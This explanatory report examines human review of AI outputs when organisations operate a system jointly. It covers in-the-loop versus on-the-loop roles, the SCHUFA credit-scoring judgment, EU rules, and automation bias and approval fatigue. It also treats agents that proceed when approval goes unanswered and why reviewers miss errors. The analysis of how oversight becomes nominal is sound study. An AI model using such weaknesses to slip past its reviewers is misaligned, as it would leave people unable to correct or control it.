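# Human review of AI outputs when several organisations operate a system together

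## Human review and jointly operated AI: the basic terms

Human review of AI outputs means that a person checks what an AI system produces and corrects or stops it where necessary. Hospitals, lenders, public offices and software companies rely on it to guard against AI errors. Research on the practice mostly covers cases where a single organisation runs the system, employs the reviewer and answers for the result.

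Many organisations split that work. For example, a software company builds a system that its customers use, a credit agency computes scores that banks use in lending, or several governments run one screening system together. These are cases of joint operation, in which two or more organisations each control part of the path from an AI output to its effect. The partners often want different amounts of human review. One may have a person approve every output, while another lets outputs through and checks some of them later. Such a difference is a mismatch if it changes the risk, cost or delay of their shared decision.

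In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a claims handler, a company that assesses insurance claims for insurers, runs an AI system that proposes 10,000 decisions a month. An insurer pays claims based on these decisions. Two percent of the proposals are wrong. A human review of one proposal takes six minutes and costs 5 euros. Reviewers detect and correct 80% of the wrong proposals they see, a share known as the catch rate. Each uncorrected wrong decision costs the handler 100 euros and the insurer 1,000 euros. The handler is the sending partner, which passes the output on, and the insurer is the receiving partner, which acts on it. Either company, both or neither could have a person review proposals before payment.

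### In the loop and on the loop

People usually call such a reviewer a "human in the loop", but they use the phrase for very different roles. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that it covers both an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They propose looking at what the person causes rather than where the person seems to stand in the process.

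Baum and Laux define a person as in the loop of a decision process (human-in-the-loop) if and only if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution or approval. A person is on the loop (human-on-the-loop) if the process produces effective outputs by default, without that person, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override an output or the process itself. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

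The line between the two falls between requiring approval and allowing a veto. On a well-known scale of automation from 2000, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a human approves, while a computer at level 6 gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. On the scale this is one more step towards machine authority, but Baum and Laux see a change in kind, because the two rules lead to different results when the human does nothing. Suppose the claims reviewer is ill on Monday. Under an approval requirement, Monday's proposals wait and claimants go without their money. Under a 24-hour veto, the insurer pays all of them on Tuesday, including the wrong ones. When the reviewer is at work and stops a bad proposal, the result is the same under either rule.

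Designers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using software tools, have to program what happens when nobody answers an approval request. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents inside companies, an action continues if it is approved, ends if it is refused, and ends or stays on hold if nobody answers in time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates a "notify" step, where the agent goes ahead and the user can undo the action, from a "block" step, where the agent must wait. If the user does not respond, however, the guide lets the designer choose whether the agent asks again, aborts, or proceeds with a safe default. If that default is the action the agent proposed, the approval requirement becomes a veto window, in which the action goes ahead unless the user objects in time.

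If an output needs a reviewer's sign-off, Baum and Laux count the review as a gate, even if the sign-off is routine. Someone who approves every proposal unread is therefore in the loop by definition, whether or not the review is useful. If the output does not need sign-off, a reviewer who watches and lets it pass makes no causal difference to it, although the reviewer might have vetoed a defective output.

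Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop also depends on which process is meant. A self-driving car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes, choose its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brake in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes, and can influence the braking only by adjusting its settings beforehand. Many agents combine types of oversight in a similar way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes escalation triggers, under which an agent runs alone until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then halts for a human. Taken as one process, this fits neither definition, because only some outputs need a person. The two groups of outputs have to be classified separately, since flagged outputs need human approval and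 the rest run by default, with or without someone on the loop.

Joint operation makes that division hard to avoid. If an employee of the insurer must release each payment, that employee is in the loop for the payment. But the handler's AI produces its proposal without the employee, and the handler may already have told the claimant about it. The claim "We have a human in the loop" can therefore be true for only one company's part of the process.

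Some researchers would rather drop the "human in the loop" metaphor. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace it to the remote control of machines, where signals ran from sensors to a controller and back, and a person could be part of that circuit. A decision on a loan or a claim does not normally flow back to the places its data came from, so there is no loop for a person to be in. They argue that the phrase is mostly used to make products look good. Baum and Laux also object to the metaphor, but they keep the phrase and define it more strictly. Their definition only partly answers the objection. The causal test settles what happens by default, but Wilson and colleagues also want to know who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any effect.

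### Before, during, after and in advance

A review before an output takes effect can still change that output. For Baum and Laux, what matters is whether the person can act before then, not how much time has passed. The handler could collect a week's proposals, have someone read them on Friday and release them afterwards. The reader is a gate if the batch goes out only after they have finished, and a switch if it goes out on Friday evening regardless.

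In review during operation, a person watches the system live and can step in at once. For example, a safety operator might follow a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. This kind of review suits outputs that take effect over minutes or hours. It is not possible when an output takes effect before a person can react, as when a car brakes automatically.

In review after the fact, people examine logs, samples or complaints. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors at one university for three months as they checked an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for a statistics course. Each tutor read anonymised chat logs and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The students already had their answers by then, so the feedback could only improve later ones. The lecturer used it to update the model only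 once during the study, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

Some reviews after the fact do reconsider the individual case. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes human involvement while an organisation is making a decision from human intervention afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM is automated decision-making) describes human intervention as a safeguard for people who have received a significant automated decision and ask for a human to look at it again. A claimant whom the insurer has wrongly refused might get the money this way, but only after asking for a review and waiting for the result.

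People can also set limits before the system acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* for agents that take too many small steps for anyone to approve each one. In their example, a research-group leader has an agent that sorts messages, drafts routine replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving every item would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and reviewing overall patterns later would miss an individual breach of confidence. So the leader writes down rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, lets it work, inspects what it did and revises the instructions. Baum and Laux class this as an on-the-loop role if the limits concern a particular use of the system and the person can revisit them, whereas a choice that nobody can reopen counts as ordinary design.

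The account by Baum and colleagues has a single principal, the person for whom the agent acts. Two organisations may each set their own limits, and somebody then has to decide which set prevails. Crowdfund Insider's *Singapore Launches Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos* (2026) describes official guidance that combines limits on an agent's autonomy and access to tools with checkpoints that require human approval.

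### What a level of review consists of

Two partners may both promise "human approval" but mean quite different work by it. A level of review therefore covers which outputs a person reviews, when they review them, what competence, information and authority they have, and what record is kept.

Organisations usually choose which outputs to review according to risk. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployed platform where AI agents help scientists run large computations. The agents can read logs and documentation and change files in the user's own project without confirmation. They need confirmation to make riskier changes elsewhere and to submit any computing job, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. Another organisation might review a random sample instead. The unit of review can also differ. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human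 Interaction Problem* (2026), some products request approval for each literal command and others for each use of a tool.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) set conditions for a reviewer's competence, information and authority. A business that uses a system's output to make a decision can claim human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. An employee of the insurer who sees a one-line summary and can only press "pay" would not meet the information and authority conditions, however well trained.

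Under draft guidance from the British regulator, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the review must come before the organisation applies the decision to a person and while the reviewer can still change it. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human was involved. Occasional spot checks are not enough to call the whole process human, because the decisions that nobody checked had no human involvement. On this view, an insurer that samples one payment in twenty has reviewed only the payments it sampled.

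*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller list, in the form of a template where an organisation records its overseers' skills, powers and duties, the signals they receive, how often they look, how they decide and what they document. The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The organisation fills it in separately for people who correct single outputs, people who watch the system's behaviour over time and people who enforce rules and contracts. These people may work for different employers, so partners can use the template to compare their levels of oversight.

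The template is for human oversight, which is a narrower term than review. Oversight means monitoring an AI system to reduce harm, with the knowledge, time and authority to intervene. Baum and Laux treat it as an on-the-loop role because an overseer supervises the process from outside and need not take part in every decision. The person who approves each claim can also be an overseer, but approving claims does not in itself make them one.

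### Three forms of joint operation

In the simplest arrangement, a supplier provides the AI system and an operator uses it under its own authority. The EU AI Act calls them the provider and the deployer. For example, Anthropic supplies Claude Code, a programming agent, to other companies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent by default asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and that users grew tired of clicking. Anthropic has since made a mode that skips most of these requests the standard setting on several plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as one reason that users approved 97% of the requests. Customers can choose a different default. The supplier thus sets the initial level of human review and decides which alternatives exist, and the operator chooses among them.

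In a chain of handoffs, one organisation finishes an output and passes it to another, which acts on it, as in the claims example. A real case is SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use when they decide on loans. SCHUFA does not grant or refuse the loans, but Baum and Laux note that the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision. One company may therefore sign a decision that another company settled.

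Partners can also run different parts of one shared system. One example is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), a planned check on visitors who need no visa. Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos* reports that the European Commission has postponed it without setting a new date. ETIAS consists of a central unit, national units in 30 European countries and a shared information system, according to IDPC's *European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority. Frontex, the EU's border agency, hosts the central unit, which is responsible for the risk indicators and screening rules. The system would automatically compare each application with those indicators, and staff in the responsible country would process any matches by hand. The central unit therefore sets limits in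 advance and national officials review individual cases, possibly with more time and staff in some countries than in others.

The forms combine easily. If the claims handler licenses its AI from a software company, a single insurance payment involves a supplier, an operator and a handoff, and the three companies may disagree about how much a person should check.

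## When one partner's reviewer counts as a check on the joint decision

### Where the decision begins and ends

According to Baum and Laux, whether a person is in the loop depends on where the decision process starts and stops. A single organisation can usually set those boundaries itself. Partners who operate a system together may each count only the part they run, and then disagree about whether a person has checked the result. Three variants of the claims example show how the choice of boundaries changes the answer.

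In the first variant, the handler's AI proposes a decision and an employee of the insurer signs it, which puts the employee in the loop. But the insurer might require a signature only for payments and send refusals automatically. The employee then has no part in refusals, although a wrong one can leave someone unable to repair a house.

In the second, an employee of the handler approves each proposal and the insurer's software pays automatically. The joint system therefore has a person in the loop, although nobody at the insurer reviews the payment. The insurer can treat the handler's employee as a check on the payment only if the payment is what the employee approved. If the insurer's software later deducts an excess or merges two claims, nobody has reviewed the new amount.

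In the third, each company reviews only its own part. The handler's employee checks that the AI has read the repair bill correctly, and the insurer's employee checks that the policy was in force and the bank details match. Both must approve, but neither checks whether the policy covers this kind of damage. Both will therefore approve a proposal to pay for a flooded cellar under a policy that excludes floods, and each company can truthfully report human approval.

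The causal definition identifies who can hold up an output, but not which mistakes that person is looking for. A partner therefore has to ask about each kind of error separately, since a reviewer may be a check on misread bills but not on coverage.

Courts face the same boundary problem when a law applies to "decisions" and two organisations contribute to the same decision. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate legal question, which their causal analysis can frame but not answer. The EU's Court of Justice had to answer it for credit scores.

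### The SCHUFA judgment

*OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2023, case C-634/21) began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

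The answer mattered because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes the right. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

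The Court concluded that the term "decision" in Article 22 was broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. The GDPR does not define the term, but one of its recitals (the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law) mentions measures that evaluate a person and gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Another condition of Article 22 is automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically.

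The remaining question was how the score affected the borrower. The German court had asked about a score on which the lender "draws strongly", and had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court held that, on those facts, the score played a determining role in the granting of credit and affected the borrower significantly, so producing it was a decision in itself.

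The Court also argued that borrowers would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Someone subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. SCHUFA would then not owe the borrower that information, and the bank might owe it but would generally not have it. The companies could thus get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

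Under the ruling, SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions for its credit scoring to be lawful, and the German court had to decide whether national law supplied one. The court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of a score and not its production.

For partners who review each other's outputs, the test depends on what the receiving partner does with the score. A signature at the bank does not help if the bank almost always follows the score. By the same reasoning, the handler's AI might already be deciding claims in the first variant if the insurer's employee signs nearly every refusal it proposes. The comparison is not exact, because the question to the Court concerned two controllers, organisations that each determine the purpose and means of their own data processing. A handler that processes data only on the insurer's behalf would have a different legal role.

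### Objections to the "draws strongly" test

Hirsch (2024), in *The credit scoring company must inform the persons concerned*, finds the reasoning unconvincing. It would mean that any company that automatically classifies customers makes an automated decision as soon as a business partner relies decisively on the classification, although the partner remains free to decide otherwise. The company would then have to inform people with whom it may have no dealings. Hirsch would leave responsibility with the bank, because a bank that decides solely on somebody else's score makes an automated decision itself. The bank could not use a lack of information as an excuse and should secure access to that information by contract.

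This would close the gap too, provided the bank can get such a contract. SCHUFA withheld its factors and weights as trade secrets, and a small lender may have little power to make it disclose them. The Court's solution has an advantage for the borrower because it does not depend on the lender's bargaining power, but it makes the sending partner responsible for behaviour it does not control.

Nathan Genicot, who welcomes the ruling in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), describes that drawback in more detail. The same score could count as a decision if a bank uses it as its only criterion, but not if the bank weighs it with other factors. Yet the credit agency has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know who will buy the score or how they will use it. Employers and insurers also use credit scores. As one solution, Genicot considers treating every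 credit score as a decision. US law comes close to this in practice, since it requires credit agencies to disclose scores to consumers, with the key factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

The Court did not say how often a receiving partner must follow a score to count as "drawing strongly" on it. "Almost all cases" was the German court's finding about one market. A handler that wants to know whether the insurer draws strongly on the AI's proposals would need figures from the insurer on how often its staff depart from them. Even those figures are hard to interpret, because if the AI is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time.

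### Plans to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under a prohibition, the organisation that automates a decision has to show that an exception applies.

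Member states in the Council of the EU have resisted that change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the change. The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the second text kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions.

The Council did want to make it easier to use the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. At present, someone can argue that automating a decision is not necessary if an employee could have made it instead. A recital in a May 2026 draft by the Council of the EU (2026) would rule out that argument by stating that an organisation is not prevented from automating a decision just because a human could also take it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive.

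An insurer could then automate a decision under this exception even though its staff could make the decision themselves. It is less clear whether a sending partner could use the exception, which concerns a contract between the person and "a data controller". A credit agency like SCHUFA has no contract with the borrower, and the draft recital does not settle whether it could rely on the bank's contract.

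The Council of the EU announced an agreed negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that this should happen in February. Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 and the Court's reading of it continue to apply.

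### Two people for one biometric match

*Recital 73* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows people from different organisations to check the same output. It concerns certain AI systems for biometric identification, which recognise people by features such as their faces. Because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified, the organisation using the system may act or make a decision based on a match only if at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it.

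The two people who must confirm a match "could be from one or more entities", and one of them may be the person operating the system. A police force could therefore get the second confirmation from one of its own officers or from a specialist at a national laboratory. Either reviewer would be in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, because the police may not act without that person's confirmation. The restriction applies to the organisation using the system, so before acting, the police force would have to make sure that the laboratory had confirmed the match.

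Under the recital, the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs can be enough. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the requirement does not apply where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match can do great harm in these fields, so the exemption may remove the second person where someone would most want one. The binding rule is in Article 14 of the AI Act.

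"Separately" also leaves open how independent the two checks must be. Two examiners may confirm a match one after the other while looking at the same pair of images, in the same software, with the same similarity score displayed above them. Whatever misled the first may well mislead the second. The log entry would show two names and two times whether or not the checks were independent.

### Formal and effective review

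A review is formal if the procedure requires it, and effective if it would stop a wrong output. Article 22 and the two-person rule can both be read as requiring only a formal review. Baum and Laux point out that the wording of Article 22 concerns only whether a human was part of the decision, so a perfunctory approval could satisfy it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe review as nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

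The effectiveness of a review also depends on where the reviewer's judgement comes from. Baum and Laux ask whether the reviewer could in principle have reached the same judgement independently. A judge who sees a risk score but also hears the defendant and reads the file could have, while a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through an AI-generated overlay could not. This independence is a matter of degree and can change over time. In another of their examples, an intensive care doctor works with an early-warning system for so long that the doctor comes to think about risk in the system's terms. The doctor can still override an alert, but will do so using ideas partly learned from the system.

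The receiving partner is often poorly placed to check the AI's output. If the handler sends a one-page summary written by the AI, the insurer's employee knows the claim only through the system they are supposed to check. With the photographs, the repair bill and the policy, they could form a separate view. Access to the original evidence may therefore matter more than which company employs the reviewer.

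It can still help if the reviewer has a separate employer. Baum and Laux warn that someone who must act for a process to run may lack the distance to oversee it, and may have a conflict of interest. They suggest making people in a different part of the organisation responsible for reviewing overall patterns and compliance. A partner could take on that role. For instance, the handler's staff could approve single claims while the insurer's staff look for odd patterns across thousands of them.

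### Why reviewers miss wrong outputs

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents strengthen it by wearing down the people meant to oversee them. Users receive one approval request after another and stop reading them closely, which is called approval fatigue. An agent also produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can follow. People are also more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

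Even experienced reviewers take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and others in which experienced software developers overseeing coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault, which is when a reviewer would be most useful.

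Long use may make matters worse. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same of AI agents, and cite studies that found weaker critical thinking and less vigilance after sustained use of AI. An insurer that has people review only the hardest 1% of claims would be giving those claims to reviewers who no longer handle ordinary ones.

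Kasneci and Kasneci add that a system's good performance makes people careless. Each satisfactory result increases their reliance on the system, while serious failures may be too rare to correct that reliance. They cite several experiments in which users often accepted incorrect recommendations and explanations did not reliably help. Baum and Laux cite a 2019 experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that giving people an algorithm's risk assessment changed their decisions and sometimes made them worse or less fair, even though the people had the final say.

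Both 2026 papers base their arguments on other people's studies, without new measurements. They give good reasons to expect that reviewers will miss errors, but no catch rate that an insurer could put into a contract. Most of the research they cite is about people using an AI system directly, and none of it tests what happens when one company relies on another company's reviewer.

### Measuring a catch rate

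A partner that wants to know a reviewer's catch rate will have to measure it, because approval rates don't show how many errors the reviewer catches. In the claims example, 200 of the 10,000 monthly proposals are wrong. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of them rejects 160 proposals and approves the rest, for an approval rate of 98.4%. A second reviewer reads nothing and rejects 160 proposals at random. About three of those will be wrong, so the second reviewer's catch rate is under 2%, but the approval rate is also 98.4%. The high approval rate that Anthropic reported for its programming agent has the same limitation. It may reflect inattentive users, harmless requests or both.

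Checking a sample of approved claims is not much better, because it would find too few errors to estimate a catch rate. The careful reviewer leaves 40 wrong decisions among 9,840 approvals, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two.

The partners could instead plant proposals they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewer stops. If the reviewer catches 80 out of 100, the true rate probably lies between about 71% and 87%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, including the kinds that cost the receiving partner most, and someone has to withdraw the missed ones before the insurer pays. Reviewers may also read more carefully if they expect a test, so the result is likely to overstate how many errors they catch in ordinary work.

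### What might improve the result

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build in pauses at important points, and interfaces that help reviewers regain their understanding of what the agent is doing. They recommend that organisations using the system train reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotate them before their attention fails, and give them enough ordinary work to keep their skills.

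According to Kasneci and Kasneci, a reviewer making a decision should see the exact passages that support an output, with conflicting sources left visible, and should justify important decisions in their own words. High-risk actions should require verification through an independent channel. Baum and Laux suggest showing reviewers where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. People tend to agree with a proposal they have already seen, so the reviewer could also record a view before opening the AI's proposal.

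These are mostly proposals, so a partner should test them with planted errors before relying on them. In joint operation, responsibility for them is also split between companies. The insurer can rotate its staff and give them time, but only the handler can change a screen that hides the repair bill. If the handler supplies only a summary, better training at the insurer will not help much.

### Whether a weak review is worth having

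A review that misses most errors can still be worth its cost. In the claims example, one review costs 5 euros, and an uncorrected error costs the two companies a total of 1,100 euros. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a review that catches a fraction *c* of errors saves an average of 0.02 × *c* × 1,100 = 22*c* euros. It pays for itself once *c* is above 5/22, or about 23%. A weaker review would be worthwhile if errors were more expensive.

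Some reasons for keeping a human reviewer have little to do with how many errors the reviewer finds. According to Baum and Laux, an attentive reviewer who lets an output pass still certifies it. The GDPR's right to human intervention lets people put their case to someone who can reconsider the decision, which is in their interest even if most decisions stand. Despite their pessimism, Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to support reviewers better and do not propose removing them.

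This is a good reason to keep a weak review, but a poor reason to let it replace a better one elsewhere. Suppose the handler's reviewers catch 25% of the wrong proposals, just enough to cover the cost of their reviews, while the insurer's own staff catch 80% and miss 40 a month. If the insurer dismissed its reviewers and relied on the handler's, 150 a month would get through. The insurer would save 50,000 euros on reviews but lose an additional 110,000 on errors.

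### What to ask the other partner

Before the insurer treats the handler's review as a check on its own payments and refusals, it should be able to answer these questions:

- Which outputs does the reviewer see? A review of payments does not cover refusals.
- Can the output change after approval, in the handler's systems or the insurer's?
- Which errors can the reviewer find with the documents available? Someone without the policy cannot check what it covers.
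- Does the reviewer look at the original evidence, and does this happen before or after the AI's proposal appears?
- Can the reviewer refuse a proposal without a manager's permission, and is there enough time to read it?
- What share of planted errors did the handler's reviewers catch, were they errors that matter to the insurer, and has the AI system changed since?
- If a claimant asks for an explanation or a second look, which company has the information, and who there can reverse the decision?

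## Why partners choose different levels of review

The claims handler and the insurer use the same AI system, but a wrong decision costs the insurer ten times as much. The insurer therefore has good reason to want human review, even when the handler has good reason to skip it. Partners can also differ in what they know about the AI, how quickly they must act, how many outputs they receive, and which laws and policies they must follow.

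### The cost rule

As a simple rule, a review is worth its cost when

error rate × catch rate × loss per uncorrected error > cost of the review.

The left-hand side is the average loss that a review prevents. With the figures from the claims example, a review saves the handler 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.60 euros and the insurer 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16 euros. If each company paid the 5 euros for its own reviews, the handler would lose 3.40 euros per review on average and the insurer would gain 11 euros.

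The break-even loss is 5 / (0.02 × 0.8) = 312.50 euros. Review saves money only for a company that loses more than this on a wrong decision. The handler's and the insurer's losses are on opposite sides of that figure, so they disagree about whether to review even if they agree on the facts about the AI and the reviewers.

Each company's choice makes sense given its own costs, but the handler's costs don't include the insurer's loss. Reviewing all 10,000 proposals in a month would cost the handler 50,000 euros and save it 16,000, so the handler is 34,000 euros better off without review. Unless the insurer hires its own reviewers, the handler's choice costs the insurer 160,000 euros. Economists call a cost that one party's decision imposes on another an externality. For the two companies together, each review saves 17.60 euros and costs 5, so it is worth doing.

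### Different evidence about the AI

The rule also gives a break-even error rate for each company. Review is worthwhile for the insurer if more than 0.625% of proposals are wrong, and for the handler only if more than 6.25% are. As an AI system improves, the partner that loses less from an error will therefore stop reviewing first.

Practitioners expect review to loosen in this way. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as energy, defence, banking and aviation. Almost all treated human-in-the-loop as the current default, and many expected to move towards human-on-the-loop. A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies wanted to start with people in the loop and then "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. The interviewees described their own organisations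 and customers, so the study helps to explain why levels of review differ, but it did not follow two partners trying to agree on a level.

Confidence gained on an old task may not be justified on a new one. The same consultant recalled engineers who gave a vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. A partner who knew only the vehicle's earlier record would have had little reason to ask for more review.

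Partners may also hold different parts of the evidence. In the consultant's field, one company may make the sensor, another the vehicle, and a third manage the data, while the energy company considers images of its site its property. The large energy companies each have their own view of who owns what. A development lead at a supplier of crew-planning software for airlines told Bosch and colleagues that customers owned much of the data and that the supplier did not have full access to it. An airline could therefore know about failures that its supplier has never seen, and want more review than the supplier thinks necessary.

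### Time and volume

Reviewing 10,000 proposals at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours, or a month's work for about seven people. An insurer that received 10,000 proposals from each of five handlers would need 5,000 hours, while each handler would need only 1,000. A receiving partner may therefore have to review only a sample, even when each sending partner could review everything. The cost rule accounts for this workload only when overtime or new staff make each review more expensive, or when tired reviewers catch fewer errors. Software-services companies told Bosch and colleagues that the work of checking AI outputs was growing faster than people's capacity to do it.

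Armed forces plan for much larger volumes. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a study from a British defence think tank, quotes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or one every 29 seconds. If each target took as long to review as an insurance claim, reviewing a day's targets would take 300 hours.

Partners can have different time limits even when their volumes are the same. If the handler has promised claimants an answer within two minutes and the insurer has a week to pay, only the insurer has time for a full review. Suppose a ninety-second review costs 1.25 euros and catches 20% of errors. It saves the insurer 4 euros, so it is worth doing if nobody has more time. However, it lets through 160 wrong proposals a month, compared with 40 for the full review.

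War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* gives a figure of about 86 seconds per decision for the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, based on a widely cited tempo of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours. This is an average interval, so several teams working in parallel would each have longer, and it does not measure how long anyone spent on a target.

Reports of actual review times are rare and disputed. According to The Cove, a site for professional discussion in the Australian Army, Israeli personnel reportedly approved recommendations from a targeting system called Lavender after twenty seconds of review. The Israeli military has acknowledged the system, which it calls a database that helps analysts, but rejects the published figures as baseless.

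### Legal duties that bind only one partner

Some partners keep human review because the law requires it. A senior architect in defence surveillance told Bosch and colleagues that national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, which ruled out human-on-the-loop operation whatever the technology could do. Unlike the energy consultant, the architect could not relax review as evidence accumulated. However, the architect expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict.

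A duty to keep AI under human control may apply to one partner but not the other. The EU AI Act excludes military systems, but the European Defence Fund, an EU programme that finances defence projects, requires meaningful human control over lethal decisions as a condition of funding, according to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026). A company that takes the funding must meet this condition, but a partner that sells it software from outside the funded project may have made no such commitment.

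Outside defence, the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match binds the organisation that acts on the match, not the supplier. A duty can also fall on the partner that receives a report. US police, for example, may need a warrant to open a suspected child-abuse image if nobody at the reporting company has viewed it.

### Company and national policy

Organisations also set rules for themselves. An engineering lead at a retail bank told Bosch and colleagues that company policy required a human in the loop for all the bank's AI systems. The lead said this slowed the bank down, but that it had deliberately accepted the delay to lower its risk in a regulated business. A supplier to the bank might have to build in an approval step even if its system had an excellent error rate. Suppliers have policies too. For example, Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use its models for autonomous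 weapons.

National policies on weapons differ in a similar way. The Lieber Institute compares Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Germany maintains that humans must make decisions over life and death, and its armed forces' guidelines reject fully autonomous lethal weapons. France also wants to ban weapons that operate completely outside human control, but accepts that partly autonomous ones can remain under human control through measures taken across their life cycle, including when people program them and set limits on their use. The UK asks for "context-appropriate" human involvement without setting a fixed threshold. The US Department of War uses similarly flexible wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

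The disagreement is smaller than these phrases suggest, because Germany also lets the required degree of control depend on the situation and the weapon. But none of the four formulas specifies how many people must approve a strike or what they must see first. Two allies could endorse each other's principles and discover only during an operation that one expects a person to approve every target, while the other thinks limits set in advance are enough.

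### Lin-Greenberg's forecast for alliances

Most of these causes apply to military alliances, whose members have different laws, forces, data and political risks. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) predicted that AI would make it harder for allies to operate and make decisions together. Lin-Greenberg based this forecast on the history of alliances and on what the technology could do at the time, and called the article a first step towards hypotheses that others could test.

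Countries often share finished intelligence, such as briefings and reports, but leave out technical details that could reveal their sources. AI systems need much larger quantities of raw data, which governments are more reluctant to share. An ally may therefore receive a target without the images or signals a reviewer would need to check it.

Time is another part of the explanation. Allied governments have to negotiate because their interests differ, and AI shortens the time available, both by detecting threats sooner and by letting an adversary act faster. Lin-Greenberg cites a precedent from the 1970s, when the Warsaw Pact modernised its forces and NATO cut its estimate of how long the Pact needed to prepare an attack from 30 days to 14. The allies' time to deliberate fell from a week to four days. NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without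 waiting for political approval.

Lin-Greenberg suggested the same remedy, pre-delegation, for AI. Governments would agree beforehand on what commanders may do, instead of approving each action. This saves time, but a junior commander might use force in a way the governments did not want.

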